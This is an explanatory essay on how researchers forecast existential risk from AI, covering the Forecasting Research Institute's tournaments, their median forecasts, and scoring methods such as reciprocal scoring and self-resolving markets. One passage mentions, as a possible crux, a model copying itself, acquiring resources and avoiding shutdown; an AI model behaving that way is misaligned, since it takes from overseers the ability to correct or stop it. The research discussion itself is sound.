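Even an accurate conditional forecast may not predict what would happen if policymakers intervened. The expert panel estimated a fivefold difference in risk between worlds with rapid and slow AI progress, but those worlds could differ in other ways. For example, rapid progress might be more likely if companies are racing each other and cutting corners on safety. Slowing progress alone would then reduce the risk by less than a factor of five.

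Nobody can rerun history to separate these effects, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare the AI models' forecasts with what actually happened. An invented example shows how far apart the two kinds of answer can be. Suppose half of all cities face a dangerous neighbour. Players build walls around 90% of the threatened cities and 10% of the safe ones, and cities fall at these rates:

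| City | Falls with walls | Falls without walls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threatened | 40% | 60% |
| Safe | 2% | 5% |

About 36% of cities with walls fall (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 2%), compared with about 11% of those without (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5%). Walls look dangerous in the conditional forecast because players build them mainly where an attack is likely. If researchers reload the same games and give every city walls, 21% fall, compared with 32.5% if none has walls, so walls cut the risk by about a third.

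An AI model could get closer to the causal answer by making separate forecasts for threatened and safe cities. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. This works only if the forecaster includes the factors that matter. The game is much simpler than the world, so the test can at best show how much accuracy models lose in moving from ordinary forecasts to conditional and causal ones. Researchers could also use the game to study small probabilities, because 10,000 replays of one position would produce about ten instances of a 1-in-1,000 event.

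## Tournaments in which forecasters try to change each other's minds

A survey can show that two groups disagree about extinction without giving either a reason to reconsider. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put superforecasters and experts on the same teams and paid them to explain their reasoning. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (some summaries swap the two numbers). The institute expected argument to eventually bring the two groups to similar probabilities.

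### How the tournament worked

In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction, so his team spent about six months writing definitions. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, though some pandemic questions used a threshold of 1%. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) points out that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe under the 10% definition.

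There were 59 questions. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone.
2. They joined a team of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, then discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
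3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone debated and revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts and arguments of other teams and made its final changes.

Participants had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words. The organisers advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000 a person, depending on engagement and accuracy. They promised prizes for accurate forecasts on questions resolving in 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they rewarded people for predicting their peers' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

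### Rewarding arguments that make people more accurate

Votes show which arguments people liked. In their 2022 proposal for such a tournament, Karger and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an explanation is persuasive only if it improves its readers' forecasts. Its score is the average, over all N readers, of

(pₙ − yₙ)² − (pₙ + Δₙ − yₙ)²

Here pₙ is a reader's forecast before seeing the explanation, Δₙ is the change afterwards, and yₙ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the reader's squared error before reading minus the squared error after. An explanation that moves someone from 30% to 60% scores 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33 if the event happens and 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27 if it does not.

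The formula also penalises exaggeration. Squared error is a form of the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the expected score is highest when the explanation moves the reader exactly to the event's true probability. Karger and colleagues wanted teams to compete on this score, which they say rewards "educators, not demagogues", because a team could win every argument and still leave its opponents less accurate.

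Nobody can calculate the score for extinction, because it requires knowing the outcome, y. Suppose an argument raises a reader's forecast of extinction from 0.38% to 3%, and 3% is correct. If humanity survives, the argument scores 0.0038² − 0.03², or −0.0009. If humanity dies out, it scores +0.0515. Weighted by their probabilities, these average +0.0007, so the argument deserves a reward. But nobody would be alive to receive the positive score. Every argument that raised the forecast would therefore appear harmful, and every argument that lowered it helpful, regardless of which was right. Adding more readers would not fix this, because they would all share the same outcome.

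Survivors of a catastrophe at the 10% threshold could score the forecasts, but they might have to wait until 2100 to score a question about that year. Teammates' votes on explanations are available immediately, but Karger and colleagues warned that the most persuasive explanations might be the least helpful. The institute can still compare forecasters' arguments with their accuracy on the short-range questions.

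### What the two groups forecast

The final medians for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

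In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that hazard, and only about ten people were nuclear specialists. Karger thought the last row was informative because experts who simply worried more about everything, or were worse with small numbers, should have given higher figures for asteroids too. Instead, the groups agreed on hazards for which scientists have a long record.

Experts and superforecasters sometimes disagreed even about risks with a historical record. Pandemics have a record going back centuries, but Clancy reports that experts gave an 8.1% chance that a non-engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while superforecasters gave 3.6%. For engineered pathogens, the figures were 10.25% and 4%, a similar ratio.

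Dividing the table's median forecasts for AI extinction by those for AI catastrophe suggests that experts thought about 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and superforecasters about 19%. These ratios of medians are only approximate, but the groups seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity in the first place. That fits the later exercise on Carlsmith's premises, in which superforecasters roughly agreed with him about the chance of a trillion dollars of damage but thought it much less likely than he did that the damage would grow into a loss of human control.

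### How little the forecasts moved

For extinction caused by AI, Karger compared the private forecasts from the first stage with the final ones. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The two groups converged less than the drop in the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 suggests. The superforecasters moved away from the experts, and the experts' final median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start.

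The gap between two groups' forecasts can shrink without either group persuading the other. Suppose both groups learn something that is twice as likely to be true if AI will not cause extinction as if it will. Each group's odds of extinction halve, so a forecast of 6% becomes 3.1% and a forecast of 0.5% becomes 0.25%. The gap falls from 5.5 percentage points to 2.8, although the groups still disagree as much as before about everything else.

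Karger suggested that news about AI safety during the tournament might have reassured the experts. The change was statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, but he did not put much weight on that, because teammates had been talking for months. The median may also have fallen because worried people dropped out. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out.

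The institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. When it contacted some of them again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

### A second attempt with 22 people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had suggested some of these experts. Others came through the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members concerned about existential risk.

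Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
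| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The final forecasts for 2100 still differed by a factor of more than 160, and many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their minds. The institute used the project to test four explanations for the disagreement: that the two sides had not engaged properly, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that their views of the world differed beyond the subject of AI.

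### Did they argue badly, or choose the wrong people?

Participants in the 2022 tournament had many complaints about effort. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. That participant's team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, and many of their notes looked hasty. Another participant thought the arguments were too complex for a comment thread and wanted calls instead. Others remembered careless answers, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, though a few such answers would hardly affect a median.

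Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly across the 59 questions. He would have focused on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, and he could not get sceptics to look closely at his reasons for thinking recent progress was more than hype.

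The second project addressed several of these complaints. It had fewer people, one subject and video calls, and the institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. Poor engagement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it may explain part of it. The concerned side put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics, and a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out its first point, that survival requires many things to go right. The institute had also picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

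The way participants were recruited is a more serious problem for the median forecasts. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One critic argued that joining a months-long forecasting contest is a much odder choice for an academic than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that the world could end. The critic suggested testing this with personality questionnaires and a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

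Karger replied that selection could work in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy with work on preventing disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who joined may have been more worried than most superforecasters. He also noted that the experts' figures resembled those in earlier surveys, although those surveys could have the same bias. The experts did not just repeat the effective altruism movement's usual numbers. Their 0.55% for extinction by nuclear war is over five times the 0.1% that the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, gave for existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a slightly longer period.

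Lack of knowledge might explain some of the scepticism. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read about it. The adversarial collaboration supports the second explanation, at least for its own sceptics, whose forecasts moved from 0.10% to 0.12% after they spent 80 hours on the subject.

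Another objection is that the forecasts might have been too low because nobody can collect a prize after extinction. Astral Codex Ten replies that most of the money rewarded other things, such as good arguments and correct answers about smaller events, which would reduce the bias.

### Different expectations about AI

In the tournament, the two sides mostly agreed about the near future, so time is unlikely to show soon who was right. Superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060 and experts by 2046, and both groups expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050 at the latest. They differed much more over AI's effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070,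 their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure.

The second project's search for cruxes gave a similar result. Learning the answer to one of the best questions in 2030 would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 1.2 points. A strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a finding. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

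Those numbers show why even a good crux changes forecasts so little. A person's present forecast must equal the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by the probability of each. If a sceptic now at 0.1% has a 1% chance of moving to 1%, their forecast after the other result must be (0.1% − 0.01 × 1%)/0.99, or 0.091%. The sceptic is therefore 99% sure of moving by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The institute adds that people who knew of a question likely to settle their dispute would probably disagree less already.

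The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about whether researchers could align AI with human goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. One question highly informative to both was whether their own peers would change their minds.

Over 1,000 years, most of the disagreement disappears. The institute takes this as substantial evidence that the dispute is about timing, but the 1,000-year question also counted outcomes short of existential catastrophe, including a fall of at least half in the population and a large drop in well-being. If the sceptics' 30% risk were spread at a constant rate over the whole period, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their forecast of existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore expect most of the danger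 to come later, or expect most of the bad outcomes to be less than existential. The medians don't show which, although the 405-year difference over when AI will replace humans as the main force in the world suggests that timing matters a great deal.

### Different views of the world

The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both starting points are base rates of a sort, and neither side could show that its comparison was the right one.

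In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This may be because some people think civilisation is fragile and others think it is resilient. It may also be because some people give higher numbers than others for anything unlikely. But the two groups agreed on the risk of natural extinction, which is evidence against that tendency explaining the gap between them.

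The institute found that the concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter said it was too early to call this a difference in worldview, because nobody had checked whether the same people trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they like. Another commenter thought the concerned group had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

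The first commenter accepted that explanation but still doubted the arguments, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. That is a fair reason for caution, but those records come mostly from short-range questions, where assuming that little will change often works well. The sceptics' resistance would be stronger evidence if they had also shown that they could recognise the rare cases in which that assumption fails.

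### Motivated reasoning

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say the deadlock would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

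The first finding also has an innocent explanation. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that exponential growth is hard to tell from a flat line near its beginning, so people who disagree about 2100 could reasonably agree about 2024. The questions that have resolved so far do not help settle who is right about long-term risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found no correlation between accuracy on them and views on that risk.

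The second finding is harder to explain as honest disagreement about AI, since it is a mistake about other people in the same tournament. It is also hard to attribute to a lack of feedback, because organisers can check a guess about other people's forecasts within days, and they paid for accurate guesses on some questions. If the believers still guessed too high when paid for accuracy, they may have sincerely overestimated how many people agreed with them. The sceptics may also have ignored good arguments for a higher number, which would have made them just as hard to persuade.

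## Scoring forecasts against other forecasters' judgments

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 today, but an organiser can find out within days how well someone predicts other forecasters' answers. Researchers call this skill intersubjective accuracy. Several methods reward it, or something close to it, in the hope that people will think as hard about a distant catastrophe as about next month's oil price. Paying forecasters only after the outcome is known would encourage them to report a zero chance of extinction, since they could collect only if humanity survived. These methods avoid that problem by paying them sooner.

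### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records on questions that have already resolved.
2. The organiser divides them into separate teams that cannot communicate.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another team.
4. Once all the forecasts are in, the organiser pays each forecaster according to how close the prediction came, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error.

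Squared errors, like the Brier score, are barely affected by tenfold differences between tiny probabilities, so an organiser who cares about those differences could compare the logarithms of the odds instead.

In a 2022 tournament proposal, Karger and colleagues suggest pairing every long-range question with one about the other team's answer. A forecaster can then give a personal estimate of 20% while predicting that the other team will say 1%. The method also works for questions that no event will settle, such as which of several policies would save the most lives or which explanation of a forecast is most useful.

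### Why honest effort might pay

Forecasters who are paid for agreeing with each other may not have to think about the future. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, predicting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreement on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing an answer while the others keep theirs. If Bob and Charlie both write 0, Anna wins nothing by answering 500 million, even if she modelled the risk carefully.

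The lazy equilibria disappear if Anna always works hard, the others know that someone in the group does, the prize is large enough to justify the effort, and everyone expects people who work hard to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls accuracy a "stable Schelling point", an answer people can converge on without communicating if they all expect the others to aim for it.

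This argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. In the version meant for real tournaments, forecasters predict a team's median, and one conscientious member cannot move the median of a team whose other eleven members all write 0. Everyone else would still do best to write 0 unless about half of each team worked hard. Superforecasters may well be that conscientious, but the payment scheme depends on their effort without guaranteeing it.

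A second model in the paper covers forecasters who care about the truth as well as the prize. Let θ be the true value, f one person's forecast and f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts. Each person tries to minimise

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + the cost of effort,

where α is how much the person cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the person expects to be true and what the person expects others to say:

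f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(f̄)] / (α + π).

If everyone's evidence is unbiased and nobody starts with an opinion, a person's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about the others' average, so honest reporting is the best strategy. A larger prize also encourages people to gather better evidence, because better evidence brings their guesses closer to both the truth and the average.

The same formula shows how far a forecaster's report will be from their true belief when those conditions fail. Suppose α is 1 and π is 3, and a forecaster has good reason to think that everyone else's estimate is 100 million deaths too low. The forecaster will report 75 million fewer deaths than they believe, and a bigger prize would widen the gap.

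A shared starting opinion also leads forecasters to give too little weight to their own private evidence. Suppose that forecasters who cared only about accuracy would move halfway from that opinion towards their evidence. If everyone instead moves a fraction k of the way, the formula requires k = (0.5 + 3 × 0.5k)/4, so k is 0.2. They move only a fifth of the way because the starting opinion is the only thing each of them knows the others share.

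Karger and colleagues propose several safeguards. Strong track records give each team less reason to expect bias in the other. Anonymous membership and extra teams make collusion harder, and requiring visible contributions to team discussions discourages laziness. Large teams make it safer to use private information. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure but important article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. A forecaster on the other team who has read the article should therefore use it. With 12 people, though, the chance is 28%.

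### What the experiments found

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people on an online survey platform to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. Each person gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by forecasting accurately, and another competed for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the third group, a lottery decided who won.

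The table gives the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's average. Lower values are better. The unscored group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average error.

| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across all five percentiles | Median time spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
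| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

For the middle forecast, scoring people against superforecasters worked as well as scoring them against outcomes, and both groups did better than people who were not scored. Across all five percentiles, scoring against superforecasters was significantly worse than scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03), producing about two-thirds of the improvement. The second result matters more for catastrophes because it includes how well people described unlikely outcomes.

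The experiment did not test the equilibrium argument, because the participants predicted the judgments of a separate elite panel rather than each other's. They could not collude with the panel and, as Lehmann points out, they may have trusted its judgment far more than their own. The participants were also told that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, and some of the benefit may have come from that advice.

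In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters did predict each other's estimates. In summer 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how the number would change if the government immediately adopted any of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the most effective single policy.

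The combined forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median for 2020 was about 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September, already more than the typical forecaster's 95th percentile of 300,000. Scoring against outcomes might not have prevented the error, since other projections for 2020 were similar, but these forecasters could earn their full bonuses even if they all made the same error.

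Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. When asked why, seven people said that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked. The theory predicts these distortions, though they were small.

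### Other ways to pay for answers nobody can check

Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods of this kind. The main ones ask people for different things and reward them differently:

| Method | What people report | What earns money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output agreement | An answer | Matching someone else's answer |
| Proxy scoring | A probability | Coming close to a combination of other people's forecasts |
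| Reciprocal scoring | A prediction of another team's median | Coming close to that median |
| Peer prediction | An opinion, such as yes or no | Giving an opinion that helps predict someone else's |
| Bayesian truth serum | An opinion, and the share of people expected to hold each opinion | Holding an opinion more common than people predicted, and predicting the shares well |
| Self-resolving market | A probability, after seeing earlier forecasts | Moving the forecast towards the final one |

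**Output agreement** began with a game in which two strangers label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by writing "lynx", because the other player probably does not know the species. The method therefore collects common knowledge and discards what only an expert knows.

**Proxy scoring** applies a proper scoring rule but uses the group's average forecast in place of the outcome. It works well if each person's own belief is their best guess at that average. Someone who believes the probability is 5% but expects the average to be 1% can expect the best score by reporting 1%.

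Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues tested this method in 2025 on events with low probabilities. Rewarding people this way made them significantly more accurate than asking them without any reward, and worked about as well as using the Brier score. But researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, so the result may not extend to extinction.

**Peer prediction**, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, uses one person's opinion to forecast another's. Suppose 20% of the papers sent to a journal are good, and that referees like 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. If one referee likes a paper, the next has a 57% chance of liking it. If the first dislikes it, the chance is 14%. The editor converts each referee's verdict into that probability and scores it against the next referee's verdict. Under the logarithmic rule, a referee who likes the paper expects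 a score of −0.68 for saying so and −1.19 for lying, if the next referee is honest.

Referees can do even better by agreeing to reject everything. Each would then score ln 0.86, or −0.15, compared with an average of −0.47 when everyone is honest. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, players soon learned to coordinate on dishonest answers that paid more, and people paid a flat fee were more truthful. The experiment was unusually favourable to the flat fee, because the same people played many rounds and telling the truth took no effort. The editor also has to know all the starting probabilities, which nobody knows for a catastrophe.

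**The Bayesian truth serum**, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids that requirement by asking people to predict each other's answers. Someone who gives answer k receives

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + w Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, yⱼ is the person's own prediction of the share who gave answer j, and w is the weight on the accuracy of the person's predictions.

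Suppose a large group answers yes or no when asked whether a catastrophe is likely by 2100. Nearly everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. The first term of the score is ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for those who said yes and ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 for those who said no. If w is 1, the second term subtracts 0.006 from the score of someone who predicted 25% and 0.15 from the score of someone who predicted 10%.

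The first term rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence of how common it is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely will then expect more people to agree than the rest of the group predicts. But the formula rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, whether or not they are right. It also requires a large group and assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs.

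Researchers have rarely tested the formula itself. They usually tell people that honest answers earn the most, without explaining why, an approach Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This makes people more candid. In one experiment, people asked to imagine donating part of their earnings said they would give 77%, while those also promised a reward for honesty said 47%. People with a real choice gave 44%. Candour may not help much with forecasting extinction, because someone can be sincere and badly wrong. In a test on American football games, even people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

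**Self-resolving markets** come from Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. People forecast one after another, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast the market has a small chance of closing, and the final forecast then stands in for the outcome. If someone changes the forecast from q₀ to q and the final forecast is r, the payment is

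r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)].

Someone who raises an extinction forecast from 1% to 3% gains 0.024 if the market closes at 4%, and loses 0.009 if it closes at 1%. If everyone repeats the previous number, they all score zero, which makes collusion much less appealing.

Forecasters could still try to influence the people who come after them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay a flat fee to the last few participants and score only those with at least k people between their forecast and the end, counting the final forecaster. They prove that the expected final forecast differs from a person's own belief by at most

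¼[(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)](1 − δ)ᵏ.

Here η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence a person might receive, and δ measures how much that evidence depends on whether the event will happen, from 0 (not at all) to nearly 1 (almost completely). If both are 0.1, k must be 52 to keep the gap below one percentage point, and 74 to keep it below a tenth of a point. A gap of one percentage point could double an extinction estimate of 1%, so the market might need a lot of people.

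The proof also assumes that everyone is rational, starts with the same beliefs and has evidence that is independent given the outcome. Forecasters of catastrophe start with different beliefs, and many have read the same arguments. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market on people, and call such tests the most important next step.

### Good predictors of others gave lower risks

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted each other's forecasts gave much lower estimates of the total risk of extinction:

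| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% | 18 |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% | 29 |

One possible reason is that good judgment helps with both tasks. Predicting others' judgments requires understanding their arguments, including ones that seem wrong. Karger and colleagues cite research in their 2022 proposal in which measures of this kind helped identify talented forecasters. But when the institute later checked questions that had resolved, it found no correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risk. If better judgment explained the whole pattern, the people with low estimates would probably have done better on those questions too.

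A less flattering explanation is that people assume others think as they do, so those near the majority view would predict it well without any special insight. The scoring could strengthen this effect. Suppose the median forecast is 1%, and two people who forecast 0.01% and 20% each expect everyone to share their view. The second person's squared error, in percentage points, is almost 370 times the first's. On a logarithmic scale the first person's error is larger, because 0.01% is off by a factor of 100 and 20% by a factor of 20.

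However, forecasters' closeness to the majority of their own group does not fully explain the figures. The experts' final median was 6%, but the experts who best predicted other forecasters' judgments gave 1.1%, close to the superforecasters' median of 1%. These experts may have learned something from the superforecasters or scored well because they already agreed with them.

Carelessness could produce the same pattern. Someone who answers in a hurry will probably predict others badly, and careless errors about tiny risks tend to be too high because a probability cannot fall below zero. Each fifth also contained only 16 to 18 people. A better test would compare people who have similar views on extinction but differ in how well they predict others, and see which do better on questions that resolve. Without such a test, the result is a reason to distrust the 32% figure, but it gives little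 help in choosing between 0.4% and 1%.

### Mistaking a forecast of opinion for a forecast of an event

The report that the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct, the first from its expert panel, confused predictions of what panellists would say with the probability of the event itself. The two numbers can differ a great deal. Suppose a panellist predicts that 25% of the panel will say that some milestone in AI has been reached. The panellist might think there is a one-in-four chance that everyone will agree it has, or might be certain that exactly a quarter of the panel will say so. If P is the probability of the milestone, the expected share of people who say yes is

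P × (share who say yes if it happens) + (1 − P) × (share who say yes if it does not).

If those shares are 80% and 10%, an expected share of 25% implies that P is 21%. If the question is vaguer and the shares are 60% and 20%, the same expected share implies that P is 12.5%.

The difference between an event's probability and the expected share of people who say it happened matters most for rare events. If the true chance is 1%, everyone would recognise a real event, and 5% of people would wrongly report one that had not happened, the expected share is about 6%. Reading that share as a probability would overstate the risk about sixfold.

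### Errors that everyone shares

The main objection to all these methods is that they do not penalise errors that everyone makes. If both teams put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the true chance is 5%, everyone receives the full prize. A lone forecaster who correctly reported 5% would lose money.

A forecaster's answer can also depend on whose forecasts they are asked to predict. Given the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for extinction, a superforecaster paid to predict the experts' forecasts would do best to report 6%, and an expert paid to predict the superforecasters' would do best to report 1%, so neither report would reveal the forecaster's own belief.

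The choice between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts can affect policy. Clancy studied whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, given that it might help people engineer deadly viruses. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, faster progress is undesirable under the experts' forecasts if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth far more than that.

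Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They call accuracy about real events the gold standard and intersubjective accuracy a silver standard, which they would trust only where it reduces noise or bias or helps predict measurable events. Their tournament design therefore combines this measure with short-range questions, and they suggest an exercise in which teams guess where forecasters are most likely to be surprised. They also hypothesize that accuracy declines more slowly over long horizons when people know that someone will soon check their work.

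Their reply is persuasive if the alternative is asking for opinions without rewarding accuracy, since the 2021 experiment found that scoring against superforecasters worked better. It is a much weaker argument for treating two teams' agreement on a number as a reason to believe it. Short-range questions can expose a shared error only if that error also affects forecasts of near-term events.

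## Bets and market prices as estimates of catastrophe

Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents suggests a probability of about 5%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 20% can buy at that price and expect to make money. Traders can therefore profit from spotting a mistake that others share, whereas forecasters who earn points by agreeing with each other are not penalized for shared mistakes.

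Extinction removes this incentive. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, since nobody would be left to pay or collect. Even a trader who puts the chance of extinction at 90% should buy it only to resell it. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, pays whenever its owner is alive to collect, so it is worth as much as a safe bond regardless of the risk of extinction.

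Whoever wins a bet on economic growth can expect to collect. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Ignoring interest, that side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 60/300, or 20%. However, $240,000 would probably matter less to people who had just lived through such a boom.

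### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays at the start and the pessimist repays the money with a bonus if the world does not end. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

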